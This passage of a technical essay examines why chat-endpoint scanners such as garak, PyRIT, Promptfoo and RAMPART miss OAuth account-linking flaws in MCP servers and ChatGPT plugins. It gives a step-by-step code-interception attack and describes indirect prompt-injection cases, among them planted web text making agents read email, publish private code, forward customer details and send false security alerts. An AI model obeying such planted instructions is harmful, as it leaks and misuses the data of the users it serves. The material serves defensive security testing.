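One server in the study let AI applications create, read, change and delete documents in a user's workspace. It accepted any `redirect_uri` and did not require PKCE. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker could combine these faults:

1. The attacker takes a normal login link, replaces the callback with their own address and deletes the PKCE challenge.
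2. The victim opens the link, sees the real login page and approves access.
3. The server sends the victim's code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker sends the code back to the server and gets an access token. The server asks for no verifier because the link had no challenge.

The attacker can then work on the victim's documents as the victim. In 2023 an attacker had to pass a stolen code through ChatGPT, which held the client secret. Many MCP applications run on users' own computers and can't store a client secret securely, so here the attacker could exchange the code for an access token directly.

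The missing PKCE requirement made the attack simpler but probably wasn't essential, since the attacker could have put their own challenge in the link. Checking the `redirect_uri` properly would have stopped the attack with or without PKCE.

Cloudflare's OAuth library for MCP servers had two similar faults in 2025. It didn't correctly check the `redirect_uri` against the addresses registered for the application, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025). An attacker could also make it skip the PKCE check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025). Cloudflare fixed both faults.

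### The replacement for open registration

MCP's July 2026 version discourages open registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older login servers. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the preferred replacement, the Client ID Metadata Document. The application publishes a file listing its name and callback addresses, and the file's web address is the application's client ID. The login server downloads the file and must reject any callback address that isn't in it.

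An attacker can still publish a file on their own site but can't add their callback to the file on ChatGPT's site. This makes it harder to impersonate a web application if the approval page shows the site's address. Applications on the user's computer get less protection because their callbacks are local addresses, which a malicious program on the same computer could use to receive the code.

Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP login servers and found that only three supported the new method. OpenAI says this method is preferred for ChatGPT, which can still use open registration. A server can advertise PKCE, as ChatGPT requires, and still accept an attacker's link that doesn't use it. According to the Model Context Protocol's current security guidance, the skipped-approval attack still applies to some servers that connect AI applications to another service.

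New cases of the most common fault keep appearing. In August 2026, four weeks after MCP's new version came out, OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) reported it in Coroot, a tool for monitoring software. Anyone could register an application with Coroot's MCP login with any correctly written callback address, then send a signed-in user a link that captured their code.

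## Why testing a single chat endpoint would not have found these flaws

An attacker could capture a Coroot user's authorization code without sending a prompt to any model, so a tester who only sent prompts would have missed the flaw. Most of the flaws found since 2023 are like this. The attacks on Zapier and Chat with Code are a harder case because the model read the attacker's text and acted on it, and a scanner can also send text to a model.

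What a test can find also depends on the scanner. The open-source tools garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo can still test a bare chat endpoint, but by late 2026 they can do much more.

### What a scanner sends and how it judges the answer

garak comes from the chip company NVIDIA and has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A probe sends prompts that try to make a model fail in a particular way, such as leaking data or writing malicious code.

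To test a chat service, the tester gives garak the service's address, an API key if the service needs one, and a request template with a gap for the prompt. According to garak's documentation, the program fills the gap, sends the request and treats one field of the reply as the model's output. A detector then checks that output for the failure the probe targets. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt, since a model may answer differently each time, and reports how often the model failed.

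In one of garak's tests for indirect prompt injection, the model has to summarize some facts about the Eiffel Tower. The facts include an instruction to print a false sentence, for example that the tower burned down in 2029. The model fails if that sentence appears in its answer. garak puts the whole "document" inside the prompt, so the model doesn't have to open a page or call a tool.

Garak also tries to get the model to include an image link to an outside site in its answer. Rehberger reported in April 2023 that ChatGPT leaked data through such images, and of the 2023 flaws, this is the one an endpoint scanner came closest to covering. The scanner could have shown that the model would write the link, but not that ChatGPT's web page would load the image, which is when the data leaves.

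PyRIT is Microsoft's tool for red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a scan as a scenario run against a target. The scenario supplies the prompts, the attack method and the scoring. Ready-made scenarios cover subjects such as harmful content, leaks and scams. PyRIT can also have a second model converse with the target and change its approach after each refusal.

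Promptfoo's basic test for planted text works much like garak's. According to Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin*, the test places untrusted content in the prompt and checks the output for signs that the content influenced the model.

### Agents, MCP servers and logged-in sessions

garak can test an agent with tools if the agent has an address that accepts prompts. It has a probe for this purpose, which is off by default. The probe takes a list of the agent's tools, or asks the agent what tools it has. An attacking model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes a prompt to exploit it, with up to five attempts per tool by default (garak).

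A second model decides whether the attack worked by judging the agent's written answer. According to garak's documentation, this judge receives the name of the tool, the suspected weakness, the attack prompt and the output text. It could therefore raise a false alarm if the agent claims an action it never completed, or miss a successful attack if the agent obeys an instruction to print nothing.

PyRIT has the same limitation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT could test what a model wrote about using a tool but could not observe the tool call itself without extra work. The evaluation also lists authentication bypass as something PyRIT does not cover. PyRIT lacked support for MCP servers in May 2026, when the contributor ValbuenaVC (2026) proposed code in *FEAT* to add it for servers on the tester's own machine.

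But PyRIT can plant content for an agent to find. In Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website*, it uploads a web page with hidden instructions and has an agent summarize the page. Microsoft's *pyrit executor workflow* describes another version for agents the tester can't automate, in which a person starts the agent by hand and pastes its answer back for scoring. A tester could have used this method on ChatGPT with Zapier enabled, though PyRIT would have scored only the pasted text.

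Microsoft released a companion tool called RAMPART in May 2026. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) says RAMPART is for engineers building an agent, whereas PyRIT is mainly for researchers attacking a finished one. The engineer writes an adapter that connects RAMPART to the agent and can report which tools the agent called. A test can then fail because the agent called `send_email` with an attacker's address, regardless of what it wrote afterwards.

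When the adapter exposes only the agent's replies and records no tool calls, RAMPART changes a "safe" verdict to "undetermined", because the agent may have used a tool without the adapter recording it (Microsoft's *XPIA*). An endpoint scanner always has this limitation because it receives only the agent's replies.

Promptfoo has the broadest coverage of the three. Its *MCP Security Testing Guide* describes three ways to test an MCP server: attacking it through a model, calling its tools directly, or connecting a malicious server alongside it. Promptfoo supplies a malicious server for the third. One of that server's example tools is labelled as an analytics tool, and its description includes an instruction for the model to call it after every payment and pass on the customer's details. The tester can set the test to fail if the agent calls that tool.

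Promptfoo can also host a page with hidden instructions and ask an agent to visit it. When the instructions tell the agent to send data to a specific address, Promptfoo's server checks for requests to that address, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent writes. For other kinds of harm, a model judges the agent's answer. Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* notes that the method requires the company's cloud service.

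Promptfoo can test services that require a login by controlling a browser and setting its cookies (*Browser Provider*), or by connecting to a Chrome window where the tester has already logged in (*browser-existing-session*). PyRIT can also operate web pages through a browser. These features let a scanner use an account, but they don't test how the person logged in.

The same gap exists in Promptfoo's connection to MCP servers. Promptfoo's *MCP (Model Context Protocol) Provider* accepts an existing token or obtains one through either of two OAuth methods. The program either logs in as itself, with no user involved, or sends the user's username and password directly to the login server. Neither method sends a browser through an approval page and back to a callback, so the test begins after the step where the account-linking flaws occur.

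### What it took to find each flaw

The table shows what a tester would need to confirm each flaw on the live service, using only their own accounts. A "second account" represents another user, usually the victim. "Setup" means the tester had to log in through a real authorization server to link an account, but the flaw was somewhere else. Researchers rarely list everything they used, so some entries are inferences from how the attack worked.

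| Flaw | Linked account | Second account | Real authorization server | Browser session | Intercepted traffic | Two plugins together | Effect only outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page made ChatGPT read email through Zapier | Yes | No | Setup | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Web page made Chat with Code publish private code | Yes | No | Setup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent sent out data from email | Yes | No | Setup | Yes | No | No | Yes |
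| ChatGPT's callback installed an attacker's plugin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PluginLab issued a code for any member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kesem AI sent codes to any address | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Platforms confused one app with another | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two linked apps | Yes |
| Victim finished a login that the attacker began | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
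| MCP servers had loose login checks | Often | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plugin servers ignored the login they declared | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| GPT action reached OpenAI's internal cloud | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The Zapier attack is marked "Partly" in the last column because Rehberger's page made ChatGPT announce what it was doing. The summary's arrival could be seen only on the attacker's server. For the flaw in ChatGPT's callback, a tester with one account could show that a link could install a plugin, but would need a second account to check whether a `state` value issued to one user works for another.

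### The login faults never reach the model

Every account-linking row has "Yes" under authorization server, browser session and outside effect. In Ines's installation in the first section, the browser, ChatGPT's server, Branchline and GitHub exchanged all the codes before she could ask Branchline anything. A scanner would send its first prompt only after that exchange. Prompting the model can't show whether Branchline checked the `redirect_uri`, because the model never received the code and had no part in any check.

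If ChatGPT's model had refused every harmful request, PluginLab would still have issued a code for any member, and Kesem AI would still have sent codes to an attacker's site. These flaws did not depend on the model, so testing the model could not have detected them.

The forced installation through the flaw in ChatGPT's callback didn't involve the model, but the later harm that Carmel described did, because the attacker's plugin used its description to make ChatGPT forward the victim's messages. A tester could examine that second stage with Promptfoo's malicious server or a similar tool. The test would show what a hostile plugin can do once installed, but not that a link could install one without the user's consent.

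The last two rows don't involve account linking, and they show that prompts can miss faults other than a missing login check. A script found the open plugin servers by calling them directly. Krut's attack on OpenAI's cloud returned its result through the action, where a scanner could have read it, but Krut first had to build an action designed to cause the fault. No prompt to someone else's GPT would have caused it.

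### The cross-plugin attacks depend on what is connected

A scan that sent prompts to OpenAI's model in 2023 could have shown that it followed instructions hidden in a document, the weakness that the Zapier attack exploited. But the model on its own had no access to anyone's email. The attack worked only in a chat where one plugin could fetch the page containing the instructions and another held a token for the user's account.

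Once a tester has connected both, the prompt matters least. Rehberger's user only had to ask ChatGPT to visit a page. According to RAMPART's documentation, the tester's request in its tests is likewise always harmless, and the attack is in the planted content. A scanner's library of hostile prompts adds little to such a test. The tester spends most of the effort linking an account, planting the text and finding a way to see the result.

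Promptfoo's current tools could probably have found the Zapier flaw if they had existed in May 2023 and someone had prepared the accounts. The tester would have enabled WebPilot and Zapier, linked a Gmail account, and asked ChatGPT to visit a page hosted by Promptfoo. Promptfoo's server would then have received a request containing the email summary. This would have tested two live plugins and a linked account, not just a chat endpoint.

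The Chat with Code attack would have been harder to detect with the same tool. It sent nothing to the attacker, so a server waiting for stolen data would have recorded no request, and the only reliable evidence was on GitHub.

One part of the Chat with Code problem was much easier to find. A user with a linked GitHub account could have asked ChatGPT to create an issue and seen that the plugin didn't ask for confirmation. This test takes one ordinary prompt and one plugin, so it is an exception to the claim that prompting could not have exposed these flaws. However, it would have shown nothing without the linked account, and it wouldn't have shown that a web page could trigger the same action.

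### Ordinary web testing would have found some of the faults

PluginLab and Kesem AI could have found their login faults with standard web tests before they connected anything to ChatGPT, so nobody should expect a chat scanner to find those faults.

This supports the case against relying on a chat endpoint, but it also limits how much of the problem is specific to plugins. Most of the account-linking faults were familiar mistakes in a new setting. The harder ones arose because the platform sits between many apps. A web tester who examined only Branchline could have found that every address and identifier check worked, while ChatGPT still accepted a guessable `state` value or another platform mixed up two apps.

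These scanners accept any web address, so a tester could probably use garak to reproduce the PluginLab flaw by putting PluginLab's address in garak's template, placing a victim's `memberId` where the prompt normally goes, and extracting the authorization code from the reply. But the tester would already have to know which request to send, whose identifier to use and why a code in the reply was a problem. garak's probes and detectors would contribute nothing, and a few lines of script would do the same job.

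Promptfoo's tests for this class of fault check whether a user can reach another user's data or functions. They could find a tool on an MCP server that returns the wrong person's records, but they would probably have missed PluginLab's mistake, because plugins requested codes from a separate address that was not one of the functions ChatGPT could call. If a tester had asked ChatGPT for another user's repositories, ChatGPT would have sent the tester's own token, and AskTheCode might have refused. The scan would then have recorded a pass while PluginLab was still giving out codes for the other user's account.

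### What a simulated agent can show

Testers often build a small agent to avoid linking real accounts. SpecterOps' *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow* (2026) describes one with three tools, for searching the note-taking service Notion, running commands on a computer and fetching web pages. The tester planted instructions in a Notion page about finding an organization's internet domains, then gave the agent the same prompt in each test so that the results were comparable.

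An agent like this can show that a model reads a document, follows its instructions and calls a second tool. With stand-ins for WebPilot and Zapier, a tester in 2023 could have reproduced the whole chain of calls from the email attack and learned that the model would complete it. That evidence is valuable, and collecting it this way is much safer than running the attack live.

A simulated plugin would not have shown whether the real Zapier plugin asked the user to confirm, because the tester decides whether the simulation includes that step. Without it, the attack would still have succeeded in the simulation after Zapier fixed its plugin, and including it would have made Chat with Code look safe. The same problem applies to anything else that the real service does differently, such as Zapier's use of its own language model to interpret requests.

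In *OpenClaw at Work*, Kahadze, a Promptfoo employee, describes testing a real agent with decoy files and dummy services. The agent, OpenClaw, could browse the web, read and write files on the computer, and send messages. Its messages went to dummy SMS, email and social media services that only recorded them.

A malicious page first got the agent to describe its abilities. In later stages, the agent copied passwords and a token from local documents into a new file and sent a false warning of a security incident to two SMS contacts, an email list and a social media account. Kahadze checked the dummy services' records and the files separately from the agent's answers, because "Prompt output tells you what the model said", not what the agent did.

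Kahadze deliberately gave the agent broad permissions and described one chain of attack, so the test doesn't indicate how often OpenClaw would fail in normal use. It does show that a tester can observe real actions without exposing real contacts. The method suits someone who controls the agent's connections. An outsider could not have redirected the Zapier plugin's email to a dummy service, but could have linked a spare Gmail account.

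### Automated searches for attacks across tools

Researchers have begun to automate the search for dangerous combinations of tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li and Liao, 2025), the first systematic study of how one tool can interfere with an agent's use of others, describes a two-stage attack. A malicious tool first gets itself included in a task where it doesn't belong. It then collects private information from the other tools' work or corrupts the information that passes between them.

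Li and Liao used their scanner, Chord, to run 66 tools from the collections of LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents, and found that 75 percent were vulnerable to this kind of attack. The danger resembles that of the plugin in the Salt Labs attack, which could have read a user's messages and perhaps called the user's other plugins. The figure covers tools that developers can add to an agent and doesn't measure how many finished products had the problem.

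*ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for harmful paths through several tools. Each path runs from a tool that takes in outside text, such as a web page reader, to a powerful operation, such as changing files. Earlier automated tests mostly tried to trigger one unsafe call with an obviously malicious request. They could miss a path in which each call looks harmless but passing one call's result to the next creates the danger.

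The program is a fuzzer, which generates many inputs and watches for failures. It uses partial knowledge of how the agent works to choose the inputs. It has to find inputs that lead the agent along the whole path, then reproduce the attack despite the agent's safeguards. In 20 popular agents with a total of 998 tools, it confirmed 365 separate vulnerabilities, with at least one in 19 of the agents. Exploiting 302 of the vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

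Testing one tool at a time would have missed about 83 percent of the flaws confirmed with *ChainFuzzer*. The proportion may be lower among flaws in general, because the researchers built it to find multi-tool flaws. But it found enough of them to show that Rehberger's attacks were not peculiar to ChatGPT's plugin store.

A third system, *MUZZLE*, searches for planted-text attacks on agents that use websites. It records what the agent does during a task and picks the places where the agent is most likely to read an attacker's text. It then writes attack instructions for that task and revises them when they fail. Existing tests mostly use fixed wording in places a person has chosen, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent resists an attacker who keeps trying. Radware's researchers had to revise their instructions several times before ShadowLeak worked reliably.

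None of these three systems tests account linking. Luo and colleagues' COVScan and the program Zhou and colleagues used on MCP servers do, by altering the browser's traffic during a login. Testers can now automate checks for both kinds of flaw, but they have to run separate tools, with different accounts and different ways of recognizing success.

### Accounts, permission and real data

The 445 plugins that Rehberger surveyed in 2023 form 98,790 possible pairs. Few are worth testing, since the attack needs one plugin that brings in outside text and another that can do something valuable to an attacker. A tester could have tried a single web-reading plugin with each of the 51 plugins that used OAuth. That would still have meant opening accounts at dozens of services, some perhaps paid, and putting data in each account for an attack to find.

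Permission is another obstacle. A test of Branchline through ChatGPT would involve servers belonging to OpenAI, Branchline and GitHub, and Branchline's developer can authorize an attack only on Branchline's. OpenAI's *Red teaming* limits customers of its testing service to submitting code or other assets that they own or have express authorization to test. A company that follows such a rule strictly can examine its own part of the connection but may have to leave out faults that arise between companies.

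Live tests can also do damage. garak's agent probe may attack each tool five times, and if the tool sends email, each successful attack could send a real message. RAMPART removes the text it planted after each test, even if the test crashes, but it can't recall a message or delete copies of a repository that was briefly public. Rehberger's milder demonstration avoided lasting harm by creating a new repository and some issues, which the user could delete.

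Cross-plugin tests take even more work because they have to be repeated, since a model may follow planted text in one run and ignore it in the next. RAMPART lets engineers repeat a test and set a passing rate, and Microsoft gives 80 percent as an example. That would be a poor standard for an agent with access to private code, because an agent that published the code in one run out of five would pass.

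A login check usually gives the same answer every time, so testing it takes fewer runs.
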